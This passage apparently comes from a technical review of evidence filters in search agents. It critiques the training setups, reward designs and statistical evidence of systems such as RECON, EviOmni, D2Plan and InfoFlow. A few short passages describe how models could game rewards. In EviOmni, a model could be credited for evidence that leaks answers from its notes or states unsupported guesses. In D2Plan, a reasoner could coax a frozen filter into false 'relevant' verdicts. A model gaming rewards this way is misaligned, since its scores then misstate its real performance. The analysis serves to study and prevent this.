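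InfoFlow's training data suggest that runs often reach the correct answer by chance or through faulty reasoning. Luo and colleagues used an untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in both roles, rather than a stronger teacher, with two attempts at each of 18,000 questions. About 16,000 runs reached the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed the lucky or badly reasoned ones, which left about 3,450, or roughly one in five.

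Training on the checked runs gave an average of 40.6% across seven question sets, against 39.8% for training on all 16,000 runs, although the full set did better on two of the seven. Gemini judged whole runs, so these figures do not show how many of the rejected runs contained a poor extract.

### RECON's two stages

RECON's filter does not learn from successful runs. Xu and colleagues first trained it to recognize relevant passages and then to summarize them.

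The first stage uses MS MARCO, in which each query comes with ten candidate passages, at most one marked as relevant. For this stage, Xu and colleagues added a scoring layer to a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained it to pick out the marked passage without generating any text.

For the second stage, Xu and colleagues removed the scoring layer and trained the model to imitate summaries by GPT-4o-mini. To get realistic inputs, they collected the queries that a trained Search-R1 agent had sent while working on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and retrieved five passages for each. GPT-4o-mini summarized the passages with six emphases, including completeness, factual correctness and clarity, producing about 1.47 million summaries in total. RECON uses the clarity setting because its summaries are the shortest, averaging 581 characters. Xu and colleagues did not check GPT-4o-mini's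 summaries for statements that the passages didn't support, so the filter may have learned to make such statements too.

Search agents were trained with each version of the filter to test whether the first stage was necessary. The table shows their average exact match on seven question sets, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Filter during the agent's training | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.431 |
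| Second stage only | 0.295 | 0.304 |
| Both stages | 0.347 | 0.444 |

Without the first stage, the smaller agent did slightly worse with the filter than with no filter. The larger agent's training collapsed after step 300, so its score of 0.304 comes from that step. Adding the first stage raised the smaller agent's score on all seven question sets, but on PopQA it still did slightly worse than with no filter.

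Practice in picking passages made a surprisingly large difference to a model that then trained on over a million summaries. This may be because imitation training weights all words equally. A summary that names the wrong person may differ from the teacher's by only two words, so the training penalty is small, but the error can ruin a search. Xu and colleagues did not compare the summaries from the two versions, so the ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) does not show what the second-stage-only filter did wrong.

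The paper also reports only one result for each version, and reinforcement learning can collapse for reasons unrelated to the filter. The comparison between the two filters is otherwise fair, since both agents could search up to five times and retrieve five passages each time. The agent without a filter was limited to three searches and three passages, so its score is harder to compare with the others.

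### EviOmni's rewards and masking

A filter trained by imitation is bound by its teacher's habits. Zhao and colleagues instead train EviOmni with reinforcement learning on questions from Natural Questions. The model writes notes and evidence several times for each question, and each attempt's score is a weighted sum of three rewards.

The answer reward measures how many words the resulting answer shares with the reference answer, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The length reward is higher when the evidence is much shorter than the passages and when the notes are long compared with the evidence. The format reward is 1 if the model puts each part between the right markers and 0 otherwise.

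During training, the same model also writes the answers, so it can be rewarded for defective evidence. Suppose it writes in its notes that Elias Varga introduced blue glass at Orsen, but writes only that "he" did in its evidence. If the model can still see the notes when it answers, it will answer "Elias Varga" and receive the full answer reward, even though the evidence doesn't name him.

Zhao and colleagues therefore have the model answer three times, each time from different text:

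| Answer | Text available besides the question |
|---|---|
| First | passages and notes |
| Second | evidence only |
| Third | passages, notes and evidence |

The answer reward is the average of the three scores. In the example, the second answer would be wrong, which lowers the reward. To produce the second answer, the program deletes the passages and notes from the input, and the model processes the evidence again. Blocking the model's attention to the notes would not be enough, because the model has already processed the evidence with the notes in the input, and its internal representation of the evidence still carries information from them.

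The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at that question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. But two attempts with rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a complete failure and a complete success. To keep such tiny differences from having a large effect, Zhao and colleagues set a minimum value for the standard deviation.

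In the ablation, the 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 38.6% exact match on three question sets when trained with rewards for only the third answer, the one open to leaks. It averaged 39.1% with rewards for only the second answer and 39.5% with rewards for all three. The scores fall in the order expected if masking helps, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Even with masking, a model that remembers or guesses the right answer can also write it into the evidence when no passage supports it. The second answer will then be correct, and the length reward will be higher for a bare answer than for one with supporting facts. None of the three rewards measures whether the passages support the evidence. Adding an entailment check like that of Xue and colleagues would discourage this.

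### Which agent to blame for a wrong answer

EviOmni is trained separately from any search agent. Training a filter and a reasoner together raises the problem of credit assignment, or working out which agent caused a success or failure.

D2Plan's run on the Hod Lisenbee question shows the problem with rewarding the filter and the reasoner together for the final answer. The filter correctly returned "no" twice, and the reasoner then guessed the distance incorrectly. A shared reward of zero would have discouraged the filter's correct verdicts. A filter that drops the evidence would also earn a full reward if the reasoner answered correctly without it.

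Such errors average out over many runs, but they slow learning. Suppose the reasoner answers correctly 60% of the time with a good extract and 40% with a poor one. If the training program compares one run of each kind, only the run with the good extract succeeds in 36% of cases, and only the run with the poor extract in 16%. In the remaining cases, both succeed or both fail. So nearly a third of the comparisons that show a difference favor the poor extract. A real search has several filter outputs that share one final reward, which makes the effect of each even harder to detect.

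MMOA-RAG, a system from 2025, trains three agents on a shared reward, the score of the final answer. One agent rewrites the question into queries, another selects documents, and the last writes the answer. Each can also be penalized for its own faults. The selector, for example, loses reward for listing the same document twice. These penalties correct obvious faults in form, but they do not show whether the selector dropped needed evidence.

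*DECOR*, from 2026, also uses rewards to train a team of three agents. The "Navigator" steers the search, the "Librarian" filters the results, and the "Writer" drafts the answer.

Intermediate facts could help locate a mistake. For InfoFlow, Luo and colleagues had a language model choose the key names that an agent must find on the way to each answer, with weights that add to 1. For a question whose answer is the sensation novel, a literary genre, the names were Wilkie Collins (0.6), Charles Dickens (0.2) and *The Moonstone* (0.2). A reasoner that gets the final answer wrong can still receive a reward of up to 0.3 for mentioning these names in its reasoning.

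InfoFlow uses this reward only for the reasoner, but the same names could help show whether the filter or the reasoner caused an error. If "Wilkie Collins" appears in the retrieved passages but not in the filter's output, the filter removed it. If the filter passed the name on and the reasoner didn't use it, the reasoner probably caused the error. Another method, which takes more compute, would be to replace one filter output, rerun the rest of the search and see whether the answer changes.

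### Freezing the filter

RECON and D2Plan avoid the problem by training the filter first, then freezing its parameters while the reasoner learns by reinforcement learning, so the reasoner's rewards do not alter the filter. Xu and colleagues say that training both at once destabilizes PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they use, but they report no experiment on this. The concern is plausible because each agent would have to adapt to another that keeps changing.

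Freezing the filter also has a drawback, because the filter cannot adapt when the queries change. RECON trained its filter on queries from an already trained Search-R1 agent, and D2Plan trained its filter on queries from Qwen-Max. A new reasoner may write different queries, and these may change further as it learns.

The reasoner may also learn to exploit a frozen filter's mistakes. This could happen in D2Plan because the filter's verdict affects the reasoner's reward. If the reasoner revises its plan but still answers wrongly, it gains 0.05 when the filter finds relevant information for the first revised sub-question. It could therefore learn to write sub-questions that make the filter report relevant information when there is none. The incentive is weak, since a correct answer earns 1.

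Removing the rewards for adapting the plan lowered the smaller D2Plan system's accuracy on MuSiQue from 33.1% to 30.2%. That test also removed a reward for replacing placeholders in later sub-questions, so it does not isolate the effect of the filter's verdict.

InfoFlow appears to support training both the reasoner and the filter. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reasoner and a seven-billion-parameter filter on successful runs, then gave the system four attempts at each of 300 questions.

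| Fine-tuned agents | Correct attempts | Questions failed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.2% | 76.7% |
| Reasoner only | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| Reasoner and filter | 34.3% | 46.0% |

Fine-tuning the filter as well added 3.3 points. Although Luo and colleagues call this co-training, each agent learned to imitate its own part of the same runs, so neither received feedback from the other. The reinforcement learning that followed trained only the reasoner. InfoFlow's result therefore supports fine-tuning the filter beforehand, as RECON and D2Plan also do, but is not evidence for letting the filter keep learning alongside the reasoner.

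MMOA-RAG and DECOR train several agents during reinforcement learning. DECOR reports far higher accuracy than a single agent, but the comparison changes the number of agents as well as the training. A direct test would start from the same filter and reasoner and continue training the reasoner, with the filter frozen in one run and trained in the other. As a compromise, researchers could freeze the filter for a while, collect new runs from the improved reasoner, and fine-tune the filter on those. This would keep the filter's training examples up to date without changing both agents at once.

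### How a filter changes the reasoner's training

Even a frozen filter affects what the reasoner learns. GRPO trains the reasoner on differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so if every attempt fails and earns zero, the reasoner learns nothing from that question.

Before fine-tuning, the InfoFlow system failed all four attempts on 76.7% of questions. If every question had had the same 17.2% chance of success per attempt, that share would have been $0.828^4$, or 47%. The successes were concentrated on easier questions. A filter therefore helps training more by producing a first success on questions the reasoner has never solved than by raising accuracy on those it already solves sometimes.

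Luo and colleagues describe the filter's benefit in terms of reward density, the average reward divided by the average cost of an attempt:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\mathbb{E}[C]}.$$

The cost $C$ is the number of tokens in the reasoner's context. Without a filter, an untrained three-billion-parameter reasoner answered 8.4% of the test questions correctly, using 2,372 tokens on average. With an untrained filter of the same size, it answered 13.4% correctly and used 1,310 tokens. Reward density rose by a factor of 2.9. (The paper gives 3.3, apparently because of rounding.) The cost does not include the tokens that the filter itself reads and writes.

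Reward density can fall even when agents improve. Fine-tuning both InfoFlow agents doubled their accuracy, but the reasoner's context grew from 1,071 to 2,612 tokens, so reward density fell by 18%. The share of questions with no successful attempt also fell, which is probably a better sign than reward density that reinforcement learning will have successful attempts to learn from.

To help more training attempts succeed, InfoFlow gives the reasoner a hint if it has not answered after five rounds. The hint is a prewritten query that points toward a missing fact. The full seven-billion-parameter system scored 23.2% on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 21.4% when trained without rewards for intermediate names, 20.1% without hints, and 10.2% without the initial fine-tuning of both agents.

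Xue and colleagues tested more directly how filtered text affects the reasoner's training. In their context-refined reinforcement learning, the reasoner receives the question, its earlier thoughts, its latest query and the filter's extract from the latest documents. A seven-billion-parameter reasoner trained this way averaged 36.6% exact match on seven question sets, compared with 34.6% for one trained on raw documents. For three-billion-parameter reasoners, the scores were 31.5% and 29.8%.

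The larger reasoner made better use of the evidence it retrieved with context-refined training than with raw documents. The share of questions for which it both retrieved a document containing the answer and answered correctly rose from 32.2% to 34.3%, even though it retrieved such a document about as often (54.4% of questions, compared with 54.9% with raw documents).

The filter may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also removes earlier documents and queries from the context. A version of Search-o1 that Xue and colleagues trained scored 36.2%, almost the same. In the original Search-o1, the same model that does the reasoning also condenses the documents. If the trained version kept that step, using a separate filter made little difference.

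Reinforcement learning on raw documents probably also teaches the reasoner to ignore some distractors. Before reinforcement learning, adding the trained filter raised the larger reasoner's average by 4.7 points. Afterwards, the filtered system scored only 2.0 points higher than the unfiltered one, even though it also benefited from a shorter history. A reasoner trained only on filtered text gets less practice at ignoring distractors, so it may perform worse when one gets past the filter. Researchers could test this by training a reasoner with a good filter and then giving it raw documents.

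## Accuracy with and without a filter

The simplest way to measure what a filter adds is to run one reasoner on the same questions twice, once with the raw documents and once with the filtered text. The comparison is biased in the filter's favor if the reasoner was trained only on filtered text. To test D2Plan's filter, Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate reasoner on runs that contained raw search results.

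### D2Plan's filter on FRAMES

This reasoner answered the 824 FRAMES questions without a filter and with each of five filters. A language model graded the answers. The numbers of correct answers in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Filter | Score | Correct answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18% | 224 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.70% | 220 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 28.88% | 238 | +14 |
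| Qwen-Max, untrained | 32.16% | 265 | +41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 27.30% | 225 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 29.49% | 243 | +19 |

The trained seven-billion-parameter filter added 19 correct answers, a gain of 2.3 points that could be due to chance. If the $n$ questions are a random sample of all such questions, a score of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.6 points here. If the two scores came from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, almost as large as the gain.

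Both runs used the same questions, however, so only the questions whose outcome changed matter. Let $g$ be the number that went from wrong to right with the filter, and $l$ the number that went from right to wrong. The gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if

$$\frac{g-l}{\sqrt{g+l}}>1.96.$$

Since $g-l$ is 19, $g+l$ can be at most 93, for example 56 gains and 37 losses. The filter changes everything the reasoner reads, and therefore its later queries, so it could easily change the outcome of more than 93 questions, or 11% of the set. The published scores do not show how many outcomes changed. If 15% did, a test would need about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

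The gain with Qwen-Max is more convincing because it is more than two standard errors even if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples. But some of the gain may come from Qwen-Max's training. A large, recent model may have learned facts that are missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and it may add them even though the prompt forbids this. Giving Qwen-Max irrelevant passages and counting how often it still returned the right fact would measure how much it adds.

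Luo and colleagues conclude from the untrained seven-billion-parameter filter's score that small general-purpose models cannot judge relevance and extract information well enough. Four fewer correct answers do not show that this filter did harm, but nothing suggests that it helped. The same is true of the trained three-billion-parameter filter.

### Questions with more hops

Luo and colleagues also report that the trained filter helps most on the hardest questions. The question counts below are again calculated from the percentages.

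| Hops | Questions | No filter | Trained 7B filter | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 310 | 35.16% | 36.77% | 5 |
| 3 | 288 | 26.39% | 27.78% | 4 |
| 4 | 134 | 20.15% | 22.39% | 3 |
| 5 or more | 92 | 13.04% | 20.65% | 7 |

They suggest that irrelevant text builds up over a long search and distracts the reasoner from new evidence and its own earlier reasoning. This is plausible. The reasoner also needed fewer searches on the hardest questions with the filter (4.99 instead of 5.77).

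The accuracy figures are weak evidence, though, that the filter's benefit depends on the number of hops. The rise from 13.04% to 20.65% is an increase from 12 correct answers to 19. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the difference of 7.6 points has a standard error of 5.5. For such small numbers, an exact version of the paired test is more reliable than the formula above. By that test, the net gain of seven would be significant if it came from eight gains and one loss, but not if it came from nine gains and two losses. On the other 732 questions, the filter added 12 correct answers, or 1.6 points, and the difference between 7.6 and 1.6 is only about one standard error. The filter may therefore help equally at every number of hops.

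### The filter's share of D2Plan's gain

D2Plan's complete seven-billion-parameter system scored 31.31% on FRAMES, 11.5 points more than Search-R1, the unfiltered agent that answered "Thanksgiving" in the mine example. Most of this difference was present without a filter, as the reasoner that Luo and colleagues trained on raw documents scored 7.4 points more than Search-R1 on its own. Adding the trained filter brought another 2.3 points. The remaining 1.8 points come from other differences between this reasoner and the finished one, probably including reinforcement learning.

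Another test kept the filter but removed the plan of sub-questions. The three-billion-parameter system's accuracy fell from 25.97% to 21.84% on FRAMES and from 33.14% to 28.13% on MuSiQue. The drop on MuSiQue is about 120 questions, far more than chance would explain. Planning seems to matter more than filtering in D2Plan, although the two tests used different reasoning models.

### Xue and colleagues' refiner on seven question sets

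Xue and colleagues tested filters on nearly 52,000 questions, so sampling error is a much smaller problem. Their reasoner was Qwen2.5-7B without further training. The filters were the same model in a separate run, a copy of it trained on GPT-4's extracts, and GPT-4. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Question set | No filter | Same model | Trained filter | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
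| TriviaQA | 51.2 | 53.3 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| PopQA | 31.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| HotpotQA | 24.6 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| MuSiQue | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Bamboogle | 28.8 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 33.6 |
| Average, as published | 27.5 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 33.2 |

The seven scores without a filter average 27.8, so the trained filter's gain is 4.4 points, not the published 4.7. On each of the first five sets, the gain exceeds three standard errors even if the scores are treated as coming from separate samples.

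With the trained filter, the reasoner correctly answered 56% of the questions for which it retrieved a document containing the answer, compared with 46% without a filter. One would expect this benefit from removing distractors. The reasoner's improvement did not come from finding more evidence, since the share of questions for which it retrieved such a document fell slightly, from 52.6% to 51.2%.

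On MuSiQue, accuracy fell from 9.8% to 8.6%, or about 29 of 2,417 questions. This drop alone could be due to chance, but all three filters lowered the score. One likely reason is that the reasoner stopped searching too soon. It averaged 3.1 searches per MuSiQue question without a filter and only 1.2 with the trained one, though every question has two to four dependent steps. Searches also fell by about half on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but their questions are easier to answer without finding every intermediate fact. The filter sees only the current query, so it may also have removed facts that a later step needed.

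With a three-billion-parameter reasoner and a filter of the same size, the average rose from 24.3% to 26.6%, but here nearly all of the gain came from the three single-hop sets, including 9.1 points on Natural Questions. The HotpotQA score stayed at 24.1%, and the 2WikiMultiHopQA score fell from 23.5% to 22.2%. D2Plan's results by number of hops suggest the opposite pattern.

Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4 compress the earlier context into a summary, and the larger reasoner scored 30.5%. The score was higher with GPT-4 as a filter (33.2%), which they take as evidence that extracting relevant facts generally works better than summarizing. But the summaries covered the earlier context, while the extracts came from the newest documents, so either the form of the text or its source could explain the difference. Deleting the earlier documents and queries gave almost the same score as summarizing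 them, 30.4%.

The other alternative dropped documents whose retriever score fell below a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5. The larger reasoner then averaged 27.9% or 28.0%, hardly better than with all the documents. The gain from the trained filter therefore seems to depend on reading the documents, not just on dropping those the retriever scored lowest.

### RECON's larger search budget

Xu and colleagues compared RECON, which has a filter, with Search-R1, which does not. Each reasoner was trained by reinforcement learning on the kind of text it would receive in the test.

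| Question set | Search-R1, 3B | RECON, 3B | Search-R1, 7B | RECON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.406 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| TriviaQA | 0.587 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.457 | 0.454 |
| HotpotQA | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.433 | 0.445 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.382 | 0.392 |
| MuSiQue | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| Bamboogle | 0.088 | 0.226 | 0.432 | 0.446 |
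| Average | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.431 | 0.444 |

RECON had a larger search budget and could draw on up to 25 passages per question, compared with up to nine for Search-R1. Some of the gain may come from this difference.

Xu and colleagues answer this objection with their training ablation, in which a system with a poorly trained filter did much worse on the same large budget. The ablation shows that a larger budget is not enough to make a bad filter work, but not how Search-R1 would do with 25 raw passages, which is the comparison needed here. Search-R1 might gain from the extra evidence or lose from the extra distractors. Xu and colleagues also took Search-R1's scores from its original paper instead of training it again alongside RECON.

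Bamboogle has only 125 questions but accounts for nearly half of the smaller system's average gain, because the average gives each set equal weight. Without Bamboogle, the gain falls from 4.4 points to 2.8. Xu and colleagues say that the largest gains are on multi-hop questions, but this is true only of the smaller system. The larger one gained most on TriviaQA (3.7 points) and only 1.0 to 1.4 points on each multi-hop set.

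The gain also depends on the starting model. The scores above are for base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. With the instruction-following version of the three-billion-parameter model, RECON raised the average only from 0.325 to 0.336, and the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 0.319 to 0.292.

### InfoFlow's gain before training

In InfoFlow, Luo and colleagues tested an untrained three-billion-parameter reasoner on 300 difficult questions that require several facts. They changed only the filter between runs.

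| Filter, untrained | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.4% | 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.8% | 3.01 |

The smallest filter added 5.0 points, which the paper also reports as a 59.5% increase in initial reward. The text accompanying these results gives the score without a filter as 7.4%, but the 59.5% increase is correct only if that score was 8.4%. On a cautious estimate with 300 questions, the 5.0-point gain is about two standard errors, and the seven-billion-parameter filter's gain of 8.8 points is more than three. The further 1.6 points from the largest filter could easily be chance.

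An untrained filter clearly helped in InfoFlow's test, but the untrained seven-billion-parameter filter in D2Plan's test did not. The reasoning models may explain the difference. D2Plan's had already learned from successful searches with raw documents, while InfoFlow's had no training in search and stopped searching after about two attempts.

InfoFlow's filter made the reasoner search more, whereas Xue and colleagues' filter made it search less. The InfoFlow filter's reports of insufficient evidence and its suggested queries probably led the reasoner to keep searching. If so, part of the gain comes from the extra searching rather than from cleaner text. A test could separate the two effects by having the filter report insufficient evidence but pass on the raw documents.

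This experiment took place before any training. The fully trained InfoFlow system scored much higher, but none of its ablations removed the filter. The "w/o Dual-Agent RFT" ablation removed only the initial fine-tuning of the two agents.

### Measuring how much information a filter passes on

All these tests measure the filter through the reasoner's answers, so each new combination of models needs a new test. He and colleagues propose measuring the filter's output directly. In a December 2025 paper, they call the filter a compressor and the reasoner a predictor. They treat the compressor as a noisy channel, which in information theory is a link that transmits a message imperfectly. The source text is the message sent, and the compressor's summary is the message received.

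Let $D$ be the source text, $Q$ the question and $F$ the summary. The mutual information between the text and the summary is

$$I(D;F\mid Q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(F\mid D,Q)}{p(F\mid Q)}\right].$$

The numerator is the probability of writing this summary after reading this text. The denominator is the probability of writing the same summary for a text picked at random. If the summary would fit any text equally well, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over texts and summaries.

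A language model can supply the numerator, because it assigns a probability to every token it might write. The denominator would require an average over all possible texts. He and colleagues replace it with an average over a sample of $N$ texts, and write $M$ summaries of each:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\log p(f_{ij}\mid d_i,q)-\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(f_{ij}\mid d_l,q)\right)\right].$$

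Here $f_{ij}$ is the $j$-th summary of text $d_i$. The first term in the square brackets is the log probability of that summary given its own text. The sum over $l$, divided by $N$, is the average probability of the same summary given each of the $N$ texts, including its own. The two outer sums average the result over all the summaries.

Suppose there are four texts, and a summary has a probability of 0.08 given its own text, 0.02 given another and 0 given the other two. (The probabilities of real summaries are far smaller, but only their ratios matter.) The average probability is 0.025, so this summary contributes $\log(0.08/0.025)=1.16$. If its probability were 0 given each of the other three texts, the average would be 0.02 and the contribution would be $\log 4=1.39$.

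That is the largest possible value, because the average always includes the summary's own text and so cannot be less than a quarter of the summary's probability given that text. With $N$ texts, the estimate cannot exceed $\log N$. He and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but it must be too low whenever the true mutual information is greater than $\log N$. On their question-answering sets they used 20 texts, for a maximum of 3.0. The largest Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 compressors reached this limit on LongHealth, the set of patient records, and models with three billion parameters already reached it on FinanceBench. Once compressors reach the limit, the estimate cannot be used to tell which is better.

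The estimate also measures information about the text, not about the answer. Suppose the question is when a patient first had heart disease. A summary that gives only the dates of a hospital stay does not answer it, but may match just one of the 20 records and so score close to the maximum. A summary that gives only the correct year might match several records and score lower. An ideal reader's maximum accuracy depends on $I(A;F\mid Q)$, the information about the answer, which this method does not estimate.

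Models with one to three billion parameters sometimes give high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a separate model with seven or eight billion parameters to calculate the probabilities. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down but did not alter the trend with compressor size. Random error can also make an estimate negative, though the true quantity cannot be, so He and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

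In one test on web pages, the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds the reference answer. Lower perplexity is better, so summaries estimated to be more informative went with better predictions. But the compressors in this test differed in size, and larger ones tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation does not show that the estimate could pick the better of two compressors of the same size.

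He and colleagues also divided the estimate by the number of tokens in the summary, which gives its information rate $R$. To describe how errors fall as this rate rises, they fitted the curve

$$\text{error}(R)=Ce^{-bR}+E_0.$$

$C$ is the part of the error that more informative summaries can remove, and $b$ is how quickly it disappears. $E_0$ is the error that remains however informative the summaries are, because the reasoner or the grader makes mistakes. He and colleagues take the shape from a formula for a much simpler kind of data and use it only as a rough description.

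### Larger filters or larger reasoners

The paper's main practical finding is that enlarging the compressor helps more than enlarging the predictor. On LongHealth, replacing the smallest Qwen2.5 compressor (1.5 billion parameters) with the 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter predictor with a 405-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and at most 1% on FinanceBench.

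The two increases in size are similar in proportion but start from very different points. The smallest compressor was too weak to read the records well, while the 70-billion-parameter predictor could already answer most of the questions that its summaries contained enough information to answer. Accuracy also rose when He and colleagues replaced a one-billion-parameter predictor with one of 8 or 70 billion. The results therefore show that enlarging a weak compressor helps more than enlarging an already strong predictor, but not that compressors always matter more.

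He and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the compressor's family, the sizes of the compressor and predictor, and the lengths of the texts. The compressor's family mattered most, then its size, then the predictor's size. Qwen2.5 compressors led to more correct answers than Llama compressors. Predictors did no better with compressors from their own family, so there seems to be no need to match the two. Asking the compressor for three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy.

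The larger Qwen2.5 compressor also passed on an estimated 5.5 times as much information per token as the smallest one, mostly because its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. The estimated information in a whole summary rose by only about a fifth, though the upper limit on the estimate may have hidden some of the increase.

He et al. tested question answering on only 20 questions from each set, generating 20 summaries for each question. Generating more summaries reduces the random variation between runs, but not the effect of which questions are in the sample. An accuracy of 50% on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points. Larger compressors did better across several datasets and three model families, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size remains uncertain.

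The tasks were also simpler than an agent's search. In most of them, the compressor read one long text, and the predictor answered from a single summary. For FinanceBench, He and colleagues used a 21,500-token excerpt around the evidence, so the evidence was always present. The predictor did not have to plan, write queries or recognize a failed search. In one exception, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model could question a three-billion-parameter compressor for three rounds. The second round added information and the third did not, but He and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the answers.

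The reasoner's size seems to matter more when the reasoner has more to do. RECON uses a three-billion-parameter filter with both of its reasoners. Replacing the smaller reasoner with the larger one raised the average score from 0.347 to 0.444, more than twice the gain from adding the filter to the smaller reasoner.

He and colleagues found something similar in a test of research reports. The predictor wrote eight search queries, compressors summarized the results, and the predictor combined the summaries into a report. Larger predictors consistently led to better scores, and larger compressors helped too. When GPT-4o read summaries from a 14-billion-parameter compressor instead of the search results themselves, its reports scored 2.3% higher and cost a fraction as much. The test had only 20 research tasks, and the scores measured comprehensiveness, depth, readability and instruction following,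 not factual accuracy.

The evidence on enlarging the filter is more consistent. Larger untrained filters gave higher accuracy in both the D2Plan and InfoFlow tests, and GPT-4 was a better filter than Xue and colleagues' trained model. A designer with a small reasoner can therefore expect a stronger filter to help, but spending the same money on the reasoner might help more.

### Gains with stronger reasoners

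The reasoners in D2Plan, RECON, InfoFlow and the tests by Xue and colleagues have at most seven billion parameters. RECON's gain fell from 4.4 points with the smaller reasoner to 1.3 with the larger. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger reasoners may cope better with irrelevant text, or that the three-billion-parameter filter may be too weak to help a larger reasoner. If the filter is too weak, a larger one should restore the gain, but they did not test this.

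Other results fit both explanations. EviOmni's filter added 1.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter agent and 0.2 with a 32-billion-parameter one. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the gain rose from 2.3 points with the smaller reasoner to 4.4 with the larger, but the larger reasoner was also paired with a larger filter.

The strongest predictor that He and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, and most of their models do not reason at length before answering. They included some newer Qwen3 reasoning models, but only as compressors. The larger Qwen3 models again gave better summaries, but these experiments did not test whether a strong reasoning model benefits from receiving summaries.

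Hu and colleagues tested a filter with models from 2026, and it raised accuracy only when the documents included false pages. They fixed the documents in advance, so the test does not show what happens over a long search, where raw documents pile up and a wrong "not found" can send the agent in another direction.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where searches are long, the complete seven-billion-parameter InfoFlow system scored 23.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 19.0% and GPT-4.1 at 14.6%, all using the word-matching retriever BM25. GPT-5, with no filter, scored 55.9%. InfoFlow's training could explain its lead over the two older models as well as its filter could, and GPT-5's score shows that a strong reasoner can do well with raw documents. Finding out whether a filter would improve GPT-5's score would require running it with and without one, using the same retriever and the same limits on searches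 and passages.

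## How a filter's mistakes reach the answer

A filter's mistake affects the final answer only if the reasoner acts on it, and how the reasoner responds depends on the kind of mistake. The filter can omit some or all of the needed evidence, supply false evidence, or report incorrectly whether the documents contain the requested information.

### Four kinds of error

For the first search in the question about the Basibasy mine, a good output names titanium and its discoverer, William Gregor. The outputs below are invented, and each contains one error.

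| Error | Filter's output | Reasoner's likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | a summary of the passage about tantalum | guesses the element from memory or follows the wrong one |
| Partial omission | "Titanium was discovered in 1791." | searches for the discoverer or supplies a name from memory |
| False evidence | "Martin Klaproth discovered titanium in 1791." | searches for Klaproth's birthday |
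| Wrong verdict | "no", with descriptions of the five passages | rewords the query and searches again |

Klaproth was a real chemist who named titanium in 1795. A search for his birthday would return accurate passages giving 1 December 1743. The reasoner's first sign of a mistake would be that no major US holiday falls on that date.

In D2Plan, a wrong "no" from the filter can lead to an extra search, and three in a row can make the reasoner abandon a correct plan. A wrong "yes" can end the search for a sub-question too early.

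He and colleagues sorted their compressors' errors into three groups. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of the errors and no answer in 33.3%. In the other 30.4%, it left out details that the answer needed, so nearly two thirds of the errors were complete or partial omissions. These percentages are shares of the errors and don't measure how often compressors make them.

The paper's examples come from LongHealth's patient records. One question asks when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease. The summary gave October 1995, although the record mentions a heart attack in 1989. It also placed the diagnosis during a kidney biopsy, which makes no medical sense, but the predictor repeated the date. Another question asks which heart procedure the same patient had in May 1995. The summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead, and the predictor gave no answer.

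The third question was about where another patient's cancer had spread. The summary mentioned tumors in the brain and lymph nodes, but reduced the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone to "multiple metastases". The predictor therefore listed the brain and lymph nodes, followed by "multiple unspecified locations". The vague phrase at least shows that sites are missing, whereas a summary that listed only the brain and lymph nodes would have looked complete. An agent that could search again could then look for the missing sites.

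### How a wrong name spreads

*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent picks a wrong name in a multi-hop search, later steps are unlikely to correct it. The agent often builds a consistent chain around that name, in which every cited fact is true, but of the wrong person or thing.

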